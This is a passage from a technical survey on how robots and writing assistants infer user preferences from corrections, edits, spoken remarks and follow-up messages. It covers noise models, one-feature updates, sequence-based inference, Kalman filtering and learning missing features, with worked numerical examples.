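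DROC stores a lesson only after the robot has succeeded with it at least once. It doesn't separately test whether the lesson applies elsewhere, and relies on retrieval to limit where the robot uses it. For lessons about a particular object, DROC first looks for tasks with a similar meaning, then for objects that look alike. A drawer with a horizontal handle needs a different grip from one with a knob, though the instruction "open the drawer" is the same for both. CIPHER retrieves lessons using only the similarity between texts.

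Zha and colleagues compared DROC with a version that reused old plans without extracting lessons from them. On new tasks that depended on a user's preferences, DROC needed an average of 0.5 corrections and the other version needed 1. For tasks that depended on common sense, the averages were 0 and 1.5. These tests were small, with three trials of each scenario. In separate tests on movements, three of the researchers gave the corrections.

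DROC had an easier job than CIPHER, because people who correct a robot aloud usually say what should change. DROC also didn't have to put everything into words, since it could store a grip as numbers. The nearest equivalent for text is to keep some of the user's own writing along with the description, as the best learning method in the PROSE test did.

### Newer systems

Several later assistants turn corrections into lasting rules, but they check those rules in different ways. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for organising seminars that leaves the checking to the user. It turns the user's edits and decisions into email templates and written policies. When a speaker asks to present by video and no policy covers this, the system asks the user and records the answer as a new rule. Users can see which policy led to each proposed action before approving it,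 and can test the policies on simulated speakers before sending any real email.

*Promptile* (2026) adjusts stored preferences based on how people respond to them. Its system suggests fragments from a user's past prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects or rewrites them. It then gives rewritten versions priority in similar situations and lowers the priority of fragments in situations where the user often rejects them.

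*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), built mainly for coding assistants, has the most elaborate check. When it turns a correction a user made in conversation into a rule, it tries to prepare an automatic test of whether the assistant has followed the rule. A language model writes examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate model call labels them without being given the intended labels. TellOnce activates the test only if all the labels match the intended ones and the test gives the expected result on every example. If it can't produce a reliable test, it still adds a clear rule to the prompt but leaves an ambiguous one inactive.

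Zhou and colleagues also measured how much difference a correct rule makes. They gave six models 19 coding tasks, with 29 preferences taken from real users' corrections. The models satisfied 31.6% of the preferences with no rules and 54.0% with the relevant rules in the prompt. Adding tests during the task raised this to 70.1%. An assistant may therefore not follow a preference even when it has the right description. GPT-4 had a milder version of this problem in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where its summaries needed 6,573 tokens of edits even when the prompt contained the true preference.

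Deciding where a preference applies is also still hard. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on preferences about how an assistant should interact with its user. The systems that retrieved stored memories did no better than an assistant with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files did better, but it used preferences in contexts where they didn't apply.

### Gains and losses

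A description can be useful after a handful of edits, with no retraining. When using its descriptions, PROSE needed about a tenth as many prompt tokens as an assistant that read the user's past texts. Preparing them took more tokens, because PROSE's refinement and checking used about six times as many as a single inference.

Written descriptions of preferences are attractive mainly because users can read and correct them. Someone who finds "whimsical" in their profile can delete it, which they couldn't do with a model's weights. But people don't always know what drives their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to choose between situations in which they might want help with drafting. People ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no bearing on their choices, which depended mostly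 on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on what people said were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their behaviour. The study was about when people want help rather than how they like to write, but users could make similar mistakes when they correct a description.

The order of the components in a description can also matter, which a user wouldn't expect. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted the components by length instead of keeping the model's order, performance fell by 11%. A user who tidies up the list might make the drafts worse without changing the list's meaning.

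Some preferences are hard to express as a list. PROSE did best on tone, such as being sharply critical, while past texts worked better for formats such as a tweet. The models tended to describe a tweet by its parts, such as emojis and hashtags, and missed the format as a whole. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) points to a similar loss in predicting a person's answers to questions. Across 995 questions and 104 people, word-for-word excerpts from the person gave slightly better predictions than a written summary did.

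A false explanation for an edit is harder to notice than a missing one. *Actionable Feedback* estimated that more than 45% of clinician-edited notes contained additions that the model's inputs did not support. If a doctor adds a test result that the model never saw, no style preference explains the edit. CIPHER's prompt would still ask for a preference, and the model might answer "prefers detailed notes". The doctor could agree with that description, and the next draft might include invented details.

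## How can a learner tell what an edit was meant to change?

An assistant writes "The results may suggest that sales fell" in a draft report, and the user changes it to "Sales fell." The new sentence is shorter and blunter, and it makes a stronger factual claim. The user may have cared about only one of these changes, but it is hard to make one without the others, just as it is hard to push a cup towards a table without tilting the cup.

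A wrong guess about the purpose of an edit can do harm. If the user only wants shorter sentences, but the assistant learns to sound more certain, it may leave a necessary warning out of the next report.

### Why people edit

The user could have made this edit for at least five reasons, and the assistant should learn something different from each:

| Reason | What might have happened | What the assistant should do next time |
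|---|---|---|
| Error | The data clearly showed a fall, but the draft hedged | Match the strength of a claim to its source |
| Taste | The user likes short sentences | Write shorter sentences, but keep necessary caution |
| New information | The final accounts arrived after the draft | Check for newer figures |
| Audience | The readers are managers who want conclusions | Be direct with these readers |
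| House rules | The company's style guide bans "may suggest" | Avoid the phrase in company documents |

Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, sorted real edits by purpose. They took 4,018 edits to Wikipedia articles, news stories and the abstracts of scientific papers, and had people assign each one to a category:

| Category | Purpose | Share of edits |
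|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Make the text more formal, concise or readable | 40% |
| Fluency | Fix grammatical errors | 23% |
| Meaning changed | Add or update information | 22% |
| Coherence | Link the parts of the text more logically | 10% |
| Style | Express the writer's preferences, such as tone | 3% |
| Other | None of the above | 1% |

These categories only partly match the five reasons. Taste belongs under style, but "meaning changed" covers both new information and corrected factual errors. Audience and house rules have no category of their own. *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia* (Yang, Halfaker and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to covering house rules. Its 13 categories, developed with Wikipedia editors, include "wikification", for edits that make an article follow the site's formatting conventions.

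An edit such as "Sales fell" could reasonably be labelled clarity, style or meaning changed, and people often disagree about such cases. Du and colleagues measured agreement of 0.36 among crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the edits that had no majority. Even then, at least one of the three annotators disagreed on 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity edits. About 30% of those disagreements were over whether the edit should be labelled style instead. The annotators were also guessing at other people's reasons, so even a unanimous label could be wrong.

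A program trained on these labels scored 0.80 out of 1 at recognising fluency edits but only 0.13 on style edits. It found 7% of the style edits, which Du and colleagues attribute mainly to the small number of examples. When it labelled an edit as changing the meaning, the annotators agreed less than half the time. *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit*, a later study from 2022 that built on the same data, noted that many of the original edits had in fact changed the meaning. An assistant that confuses such edits with style edits will learn a stylistic preference from a change to the facts.

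All of these edits were to formal documents. Personal preferences probably account for more than 3% of the edits people make to their own emails. Edits can also have several purposes at once. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) surveyed this research in *Making Revisions Understandable* and found that most work still assigns each edit only one purpose.

### Updating one feature at a time

Robotics researchers have tried several ways to narrow down what a push was meant to change. The simplest is a rule that assumes the person means to change only one feature at any moment. Losey and colleagues compared this rule with the usual update, which changes the weight of every feature that differs between the planned and intended paths.

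To find that feature, the robot would ideally work out how its best path would change if the weight on feature i changed slightly. This gives a direction, Jᵢ, in which the features should move. Writing D for the change in features that the push actually caused, the model is

P(D | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · D|)

The more closely the push lines up with Jᵢ, the more likely the person wanted to change feature i. Calculating Jᵢ takes too long during a push, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then only has to find the feature that changed most and update only that feature's weight.

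In the earlier mug example, the push changed the height by 1 and the detour by 0.4. Under this rule the weight on height would still fall to −0.5, but the weight on detours would stay at −1. The robot would choose the same low route as before, without learning anything about detours.

Losey and colleagues first tried the one-feature rule on a simulated person who wanted to move a cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their body as well. With the usual update, the robot learned that the cup's distance from the person mattered, which the person then had to undo. The person made corrections in an average of 5.24 time steps with the usual update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. When the person made no mistakes, the two methods worked equally well. The one-feature rule can help only if the accidental change is usually smaller than the intended one.

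Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm carrying a cup. The arm held the cup too high in both tasks, and in the second it also held the cup at the wrong angle. With the one-feature rule, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. In the second task, where both weights were wrong, the robot also ended up with more accurate weights.

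When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule brought the cup's final angle closer to the ideal but left its height further off, which surprised the researchers. This may be because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, and the robot learned nothing about height from those. The choice of rule had no significant effect on how hard or how long people pushed. The researchers had also told participants how each rule worked, so some may have adjusted their pushes to suit it.

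A text version would score the draft and the revision on several features and update only the one that changed most. If a user cut a seven-word draft to "Sales fell," the assistant would probably learn a preference for brevity, even if the user meant to strengthen the claim.

The answer also depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose an edit raises brevity by 0.7 and certainty by 0.4. The learner would choose brevity because it changed more. If the designer had made the certainty scale twice as sensitive, certainty would have risen by 0.8, and the learner would choose that instead. The robot's designers gave all its features the same sensitivity. For text, it is much less clear how many deleted words should count as much as changing "may suggest" to a plain statement.

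An edit record also contains all the changes at once, whereas a person correcting a robot can adjust the cup's height and then its angle a moment later. A program would first have to split the revision into separate edits. The usual steps, according to Lan and colleagues, are to divide both texts into units, match the units and find the differences. They warn that a mistake in an early step carries through to the labels.

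Losey and colleagues tested the rule only on robots. Du and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for text, because they also labeled each edit with a single purpose. Revision models trained with these labels did better on automatic measures than models trained without them, which suggests that even a single, incomplete label is useful. But those models learned to revise text in general, not to infer what one user wants.

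### Reading corrections as a sequence

The one-feature rule still interprets each correction separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing the first arm away from the wet area squeezes the bag. A robot that learns from this push alone may conclude that squeezing is fine. The person then moves the other arm, which restores the bag's shape and shows that they did not mean to squeeze it.

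Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of K corrections under each candidate objective θ:

S(θ) = Σ ρ^(K−t) R(ξₜ; θ) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖²

Here ξₜ is the path after correction t, and aₜ is the correction itself. The number γ sets the penalty for effort, and ρ reduces the influence of earlier paths. The robot compares S(θ) with S*(θ), the best score that any K corrections could have achieved under the same objective. The probability of the sequence is then roughly

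exp(S(θ) − S*(θ))

An objective is plausible if the person's corrections are nearly as good as the best possible corrections for that objective. Finding the best corrections, S*, is slow, so the robot calculates them in advance for a set of candidate objectives.

The same calculation works for text. Suppose the user first changes the sentence to "Sales fell", then adds "These figures are provisional" at the end of the paragraph. The first edit suggests a taste for bold claims. Together, the edits suggest that the user wants the uncertainty stated once, in plain words. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

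| | If the user wants bold claims | If the user wants uncertainty stated once |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after the first edit | 2 | 0 |
| Reward after both edits | 1 | 3 |
| Best possible reward after one edit | 2 | 1 |
| Best possible reward after two edits | 2 | 3 |

After the first edit, the text gets the highest possible score for someone who wants bold claims, and one point less than the highest for someone who wants the uncertainty stated once. So the learner favours bold claims by 2.7 to 1.

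With ρ = 0.5 and no penalty for effort, the two edits together score 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 out of a possible 3 for bold claims, and 0.5 × 0 + 3 = 3 out of a possible 3.5 for stating the uncertainty once. The learner therefore favours the second explanation by 1.6 to 1. If it had treated the edits as independent, it would have counted one lost point against each explanation and could not have chosen between them.

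Nine people tested the method on a real pair of robot arms, with five attempts each. The robot had three candidate objectives, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. It identified the correct one in 82% of cases when it used the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent. Fifteen other people steered simulated robots in a web browser. The final path was about as informative as the sequence with one robot, but much less informative with two. The order of corrections seems to matter most when people cannot fix everything.

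An edit record, like the final path, leaves out the steps in between. This may matter less for text, because a writer can usually get every part of a document right in the end. But Du and colleagues point out that writers also work in rounds, because they cannot attend to every demand at once. In one abstract in their data, the author added a clause beginning with "nevertheless", changed that word to "although" in the next version, and then changed it back. A learner that saw only one of these changes could infer a preference for either word, depending on which change it saw.

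A word processor could record this history, but Lan and colleagues say that research often treats edits as isolated events. They list modelling how a writer's purposes develop as future work.

### Adding a reason in words

People can also explain a correction as they make it, and *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from both the correction and the explanation. For example, a driver in a semi-autonomous car turns the wheel and says "Stay away from the cones!" The turn moves the car away from a traffic cone, but also away from a puddle and out of its lane. The remark makes clear that the driver meant to avoid the cone.

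A language model first decides which features the remark is about. A second call to a language model suggests how much each weight should change and how confident it is. Both calls also receive the change in features that the push caused. For each feature i, the car then updates its weight by the formula

θᵢ,new = θᵢ + (σᵢ²Dᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

Dᵢ is the change caused by the push, μᵢ is the change in weight suggested by the language model, and σᵢ² is the uncertainty of that suggestion. Λᵢ sets how strongly the car's update favors the current weight. It is low for features the remark is about and high for the rest.

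When the uncertainty in the language model's output, σᵢ², is close to zero, the weight changes by about μᵢ. When σᵢ² is very large, the weight changes by about Dᵢ/Λᵢ, the usual update from a push alone.

Suppose the driver's turn increases the distance from both the cone and the puddle by 0.4. Let Λ be 1 for features the remark is about and 100 for the others. For the vague remark "Stay away!", the model suggests a change of 0.2 for both features, with an uncertainty of 4. For "Stay away from the cones!", it suggests 0.8 for the cone with an uncertainty of 0.25, and no change for the puddle with an uncertainty of 4. The weights change as follows:

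| Feature | Push alone | Push and "Stay away!" | Push and "Stay away from the cones!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the cone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Distance from the puddle | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.004 |

The vague remark hardly changes the result, but the specific remark nearly doubles the update for the cone and almost cancels the update for the puddle.

Fifteen people used speech and pushes on a steering wheel to teach a simulated car to drive in a way they had just seen. The average error was 0.46 with both, which was statistically significantly lower than the 0.58 with pushes alone and the 0.57 with language alone. But the "language alone" version still gave the language model information about what the push had changed, and left the push out only of the final formula. Removing that information made the results worse in simulations, so speech with no push at all would probably have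 had an error above 0.57.

The improvement over pushes alone was about 21%, much less than the reduction of over 70% that Abi Nader and colleagues report in simulation. The simulated remarks referred directly to the car's features, while real people said things like "move to the right lane". One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" instead of "cone". The method handled both because it could check the words against the push and the scene. Participants found the car more understandable and collaborative than one that learned only from pushes, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

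In *Don't Yell at Your Robot*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) call physical corrections "unambiguous" compared with language. Their robot chooses from a short list of actions, such as moving a pot to the stove or to a chopping board, and a push towards the stove rules out most of the list. So how ambiguous a correction is depends on how many explanations the learner has to consider, and an edit to a text usually has many.

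The equivalent for text is a comment attached to an edit. If a user changed a sentence to "Sales fell" and commented "The final accounts are in," the assistant would know that the edit wasn't a matter of taste and that it had no reason to change its style. Lan and colleagues list several collections that pair edits with editors' comments, and cite work in which written descriptions of the edits helped models produce better revisions. Like the work on category labels, this work tests how well a model revises a text when given a reason, not what it learns about the person who gave it.

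### Follow-up messages as reasons

Few people will write a comment for every edit, but chatbot users often explain what was wrong with a reply because they want a better one. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on these messages without needing anyone to label them as praise or complaint.

The model scores each word of its own reply twice, once as it originally wrote it and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. If x is the conversation so far, y the reply and o the next message, the training signal for word i is

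Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)

Suppose a draft email begins with "Hey", which had a probability of 0.2. The user replies, "Make it more formal." With that message in the prompt, the probability of "Hey" falls to 0.02, so its score is log(0.02/0.2), or −2.3. The recipient's name is as probable as before, so it scores 0. Training makes words with negative scores less likely and words with positive scores more likely, so the model learns which words to change from the user's message.

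In an example like this one, Kleine Buening and colleagues found strongly negative scores for "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". When the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, all the scores were close to zero. The model therefore learns little from messages unrelated to its reply.

They trained Qwen3 8B on 14,000 real conversations chosen for signs of feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on randomly selected conversations produced smaller gains on both tests and a slight decline on difficult maths and coding prompts. These results are more encouraging than the mixed ones that Liu and colleagues got from real chats.

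Those tests measure general quality, so to study individual preferences, the researchers simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained version of Qwen3 4B beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. The same language model wrote the user's messages and judged the answers, so real users might see a smaller benefit.

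The method can also apply a user's reason too broadly. Suppose the user replies to the sales report, "The final accounts are in, so say it plainly." With this message in the prompt, "may suggest" becomes less probable, and training makes the model less likely to write it in the original context, where it had no final accounts. The model learns to hedge less in other reports, even though the user's reason applied only to this one. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise a related safety concern, that their method does not distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

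### Changing the situation instead

All of these methods start from a change to the machine's behaviour. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the behaviour fixed and lets the person change the scene. If a robot arm passes over a laptop, the person can move the laptop until the same movement becomes acceptable. The arm's posture, speed and path length stay the same, so they cannot be the reason for the correction.

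The FERRET system learns from a series of such scenes, running from bad to acceptable. It trains a neural network to score each scene as better than the one before. One version of the network, the relational model, represents every object by its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop to the left then has the same effect as moving the hand to the right, so the system can learn from corrections to either.

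Ngui and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to avoid the laptop but could ignore a cup next to it. When the corrections moved the robot, it moved away from both objects, and none of the models could identify which one it had to avoid. When the corrections moved only the laptop, the relational model learned something close to the right answer. Two other versions, which had to infer the relations between objects, marked too large an area as forbidden. An older method couldn't connect the penalty with the laptop at all.

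Moving the laptop therefore provided the missing evidence, but only one of the models could use it well. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is still unclear whether untrained users would know which object to move. The researchers plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

For text, the equivalent is to keep the sentence and change the circumstances. An assistant could ask whether the user would have kept "The results may suggest that sales fell" in a different situation. The answers would depend on the reason for the edit:

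| Would the user keep the original sentence if... | New information | Taste | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| the figures were still provisional? | Yes | No | No |
| the report were for analysts instead of managers? | No | No | Yes |

Two questions are enough to tell these three reasons apart. A user whose company bans "may suggest" would give the same answers as one who removed it as a matter of taste, so the assistant would need a third question, perhaps about a personal email.

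Ngui and colleagues tested their idea only on robots. DoubleAgents is the most similar of the writing tools described earlier, because it lets users try a fixed policy on different simulated speakers. Users can check a rule they already have this way, whereas the questions in the table would help the assistant find the rule.

### When to ask

Unlike the robot that learns from pushes, a writing assistant has time to gather information and can easily ask the user a question. The burden falls mainly on the user, who has to stop and answer.

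Suppose the assistant estimates a 60% chance that "Sales fell" reflects taste and a 40% chance that it reflects new information. If it assumes taste and is wrong, the user will spend a minute repairing later drafts. Not asking would therefore waste an average of 0.4 × 60 = 24 seconds, so a question that takes five seconds to answer is worthwhile. If the assistant were 95% sure that the edit reflected taste, the average would be only three seconds, and it should not ask. It should also not ask if every likely explanation leads to the same next draft.

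This calculation assumes that the user answers correctly, but Lai, Buçinca and colleagues found that people can misjudge their own reasons. An assistant could therefore treat the answer as evidence to weigh against the edit, as QuickLAP does with speech. If a user says they dislike hedging but keeps "may" in the next three reports, the assistant should start to doubt the answer.

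## How noisy are edits, and what if the learner lacks the idea behind them?

A user who says they dislike hedging but keeps "may" in three reports might have misjudged their own taste or just been careless. The effects of random carelessness average out over many edits, but more edits won't help if the user makes the same kind of error every time.

Suppose a user's ideal email has 80 words. The assistant notes the length of each version the user keeps and takes the average. Random slips scatter these lengths around 80, with a standard deviation of 20 words. A second user has the same ideal and makes the same slips, but also tends to stop cutting too soon, which leaves emails 15 words too long on average. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the assistant's estimate, in words:

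| Number of edits | Random slips only | Random slips and stopping too soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 |
| 25 | 4 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 15.1 |

After 100 edits, the assistant will be confident that the second user wants about 95 words. It can't detect the mistake from the lengths, because a user who really wanted 95 words would produce the same lengths.

### Several people editing the same text

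Researchers can learn about noise in edits by having several people edit the same text. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 professional translators working on machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. First, three translators for each language corrected the same texts separately. The researchers labelled a passage a major error if all three changed it and a minor error if two did, reasoning that people are more likely to agree about serious errors than about small changes.

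A made-up example shows how well such a rule might work. Suppose each translator fixes a real error 90% of the time and changes an acceptable phrase to suit their own taste 30% of the time. All three would then change 73% of the real errors but only 3% of the acceptable phrases. At least two would change 97% of the errors, but also 22% of the acceptable phrases. So unanimous changes would mostly be necessary, while changes made by at least two translators would include many that only reflect taste. This assumes that the translators' tastes are independent, which may not be true of people with similar training.

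Another 24 translators edited the same texts, and their speeds varied widely. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing times when it included the translator's identity and the passage, but only 41% without them. Highlighting suspected errors slowed two-thirds of the translators on medical abstracts, some by half, but sped up the same proportion on social media posts. The time someone spends on an edit is therefore a poor measure of how bad the draft was.

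For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, about 7.6 per paragraph. They had largely agreed on what was wrong with AI-written text, and the researchers sorted the faults into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. When experts later compared versions, they mostly preferred paragraphs edited by another writer to those edited by a model, and both to the originals.

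This supports the assumption that a revision is usually better than its draft, at least when professionals do the editing. But the writers used the seven categories as they worked, which probably made their edits more alike. Also, people who agree that a sentence is a cliché can still replace it with very different sentences.

An assistant with only one user learns little about that user in particular from an edit that nearly everyone would make, such as deleting a cliché. An edit that few others would make could be a personal preference or a slip, and the assistant may have to wait and see whether the user makes it again.

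### How much should one edit count?

In the noisily rational model, the weight of a single edit depends on the rationality coefficient, β. (This is not the β in direct preference optimization.) The probability that the user prefers the revision to the draft is

P(y′ ≻ y | x) = σ(β(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

If the rewards were known, β would be easy to estimate. A user who picks the better text 95% of the time when its reward is one point higher has a β of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A user who picks it 60% of the time has a β of about 0.4.

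Suppose an edit has two possible explanations. If the first is right, the revision is two points better than the draft, and if the second is right, it is one point worse. The table shows how strongly the edit favours the first explanation, and how many such edits the learner needs to favour it by at least 20 to 1:

| β | Odds after one edit | Edits needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 | 21 |
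| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 150 to 1 | 1 |

A learner that sets β too high draws firm conclusions from a slip, while one that sets it too low makes the user repeat the same correction many times. No value of β describes a user who always stops cutting too soon, because the model assumes the best option is also the most likely.

A learner can also keep track of its own uncertainty. The Kalman filter is a standard way to do this for a changing quantity that can only be measured with noise. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) gives the one-dimensional formula

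K = σ² / (σ² + r²)

Here σ² is the variance of the learner's current estimate, and r² is the variance of the noise in a new observation. The estimate moves a fraction K of the way towards the observation.

Suppose the assistant first estimates that the user wants 120 words, with a variance of 400, and that the noise in each edit also has a variance of 400. If the user cuts the first email to 80 words, K is 1/2 and the estimate falls to 100. The variance also halves, so K is 1/3 for the next email, then 1/4, and so on, whereas the robot's α stays constant. If the user's taste drifts, the filter adds some variance before each observation. With 20 added per email, K would settle at 0.2 instead of shrinking towards zero, so the assistant could keep adapting.

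*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) applied this filter to a robot's feature weights. It replaces α in the preference perceptron with a matrix that makes larger changes to the weights the robot is less sure of. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, and a table is nearby. A robot with a single best estimate of the weights will avoid both, while one with the filter can be confident about the laptop's weight and unsure about the table's.

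The robot can use this uncertainty to decide where to practise. Before the person makes a correction in a given scene, the filter can predict how much it would reduce the uncertainty. Once the person stops giving corrections, the robot can plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate together with versions one standard deviation higher or lower, and picks the path with the best worst-case reward.

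A writing assistant could choose between drafts in the same way. Suppose it estimates a weight of 0.6 for brevity, give or take 0.1, and a weight of 0.3 for bold claims, give or take 0.5:

| Draft | Brevity | Boldness | Score with best estimate | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Careful | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The best estimate favours the bold draft, but the cautious rule chooses the careful one, because the user may in fact dislike bold claims.

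In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, robots with the filter learned faster than one with the preference perceptron. The simulated person broke the filter's assumption of random noise by moving only the worst waypoint each time. But the person always moved it towards the right path, so the test didn't cover someone who consistently pushes the wrong way.

### Training the update rule to expect noise

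In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) change the update rule. They start from the condition under which an update brings the learned weights closer to the true ones. A working robot cannot check this condition because the true weights are unknown, but in a simulation the designers choose them.

They therefore simulate many people whose objectives come from a list the designers consider likely. Each person's push is the ideal push plus an error, which can include random noise and a constant bias. A neural network learns to adjust the robot's update so that the update meets the condition as often as possible. The adjustment can never be larger than the original update, so people can still teach the robot something unexpected.

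For example, suppose the designers expect people either to want the robot to avoid a laptop or not to care about it. Many slightly different pushes will then lead the robot to one of these two conclusions, whereas the ordinary rule might have left it in between.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm three tasks. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the robot and it performed better than with the one-feature rule. However, the designers' list of likely objectives included two of the three tasks. In simulations where the list was wrong, StROL did about as well as the older methods. When the simulated people were noisier and more biased than in training, StROL kept its advantage on the robot arm but lost it in a driving task.

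A company could train a similar rule for edits by finding out which preferences are common among its users. The rule would probably need fewer edits from a typical user but might misread an unusual user.

### When no known feature explains the correction

These methods all assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. If it doesn't, a deliberate push can look like noise. Suppose a robot has a feature for a cup's height but not its angle. Someone turns the cup upright and lowers it slightly in the process. The robot will then learn that the person wants the cup lower, even though they had no preference about its height.

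*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the rationality coefficient, β, to detect this. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it from each push. A low value means that the push makes little sense given the features the robot knows. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the general version of the method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1.

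Calculating β for every possible objective would take too long during a push, so the robot uses a shortcut:

1. It works out the path the push would produce, and the features of that path.
2. It finds the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same features.
3. It compares u* with the actual push, u_h, using the formula

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in a push and λ sets the penalty for effort. If the person pushed much harder than necessary to produce those features, they were probably trying to change something else.

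Suppose a push has only two dimensions, down and sideways, λ is 1, and the robot knows only about height. If someone pushes with a force of 3 down and 1 sideways, the squared size of the push is 10. A push of 3 straight down, which is u* here, would have lowered the cup just as much, with a squared size of 9. The difference is 1, so β̂ is 2/(2 × 1) = 1. If the person instead pushes 1 down and 3 sideways, u* has a squared size of 1. The difference is then 9, so β̂ is 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11.

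To find out which values of β̂ count as low, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one particular feature, then calculated β̂ with and without that feature in the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher with the feature in the list, and close to zero without it. Even when the feature was missing, the pushes noticeably changed the features that were in the list, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned something false from them.

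The robot uses this data to estimate w, the probability that a known feature explains the push. The update becomes

θ_new = θ + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The robot follows the ordinary rule when w is 1 and learns nothing when w is 0. In the earlier mug example, the ordinary rule lowered the weight on height by 0.5. With w = 0.1, the weight would fall by only 0.05.

Twelve more people tested the method on a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature that the person had to correct, the new rule led to lower regret than the ordinary rule, and the weights shifted less. The two rules did not differ significantly in the other tasks, so the extra caution did no clear harm. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new rule but did not rate the robot as better at understanding or completing the task. That makes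 sense, since ignoring a push doesn't give the person what they wanted.

A low β̂ doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because the person may just be bad at pushing. Mehta and colleagues point out that the robot may then learn nothing from that person. A robot's feature can also differ from the human idea it stands for. In a related test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm by hand and keep the cup close to the table. The path that scored best on the robot's feature dropped to the table at once and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, though the robot could identify the right objective from all 12 together.

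The opposite error occurs when a correction meant for a missing feature also fits a known one. Bobu and colleagues had people keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of the routes also kept the cup away from a laptop, and after one of these the robot became confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Similarly, an assistant with a feature for brevity but none for certainty would confidently take the change to "Sales fell" as a request for shorter text.

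### Teaching the missing feature

The confidence test can prevent false learning, but it doesn't give the robot the idea it lacks. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, or FERL, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), lets the person teach that idea. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces, which are movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions.

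A neural network learns the feature from these traces. Each position should score higher than all the later ones in the same trace, so a trace with 39 positions provides 741 comparisons. The network learns from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows for some mistakes in the order. It also learns to give all traces similar starting values and similar ending values. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the push it couldn't explain to update that weight.

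Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a method that learned a whole reward function from demonstrations, using three tasks with one feature missing. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every number of traces or demonstrations tested, up to ten. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer to experts' features than to random ones, and rewards built on them were more accurate than those the other method learned from expert demonstrations.

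But the researchers had told these people which feature to teach. Someone who corrects a robot at home may not know exactly what bothered them, or may have in mind something abstract, such as comfort, that is hard to show with a movement. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can teach several features one at a time before showing the robot how to combine them. FERRET adds traces in which the person moves an object instead of the arm.

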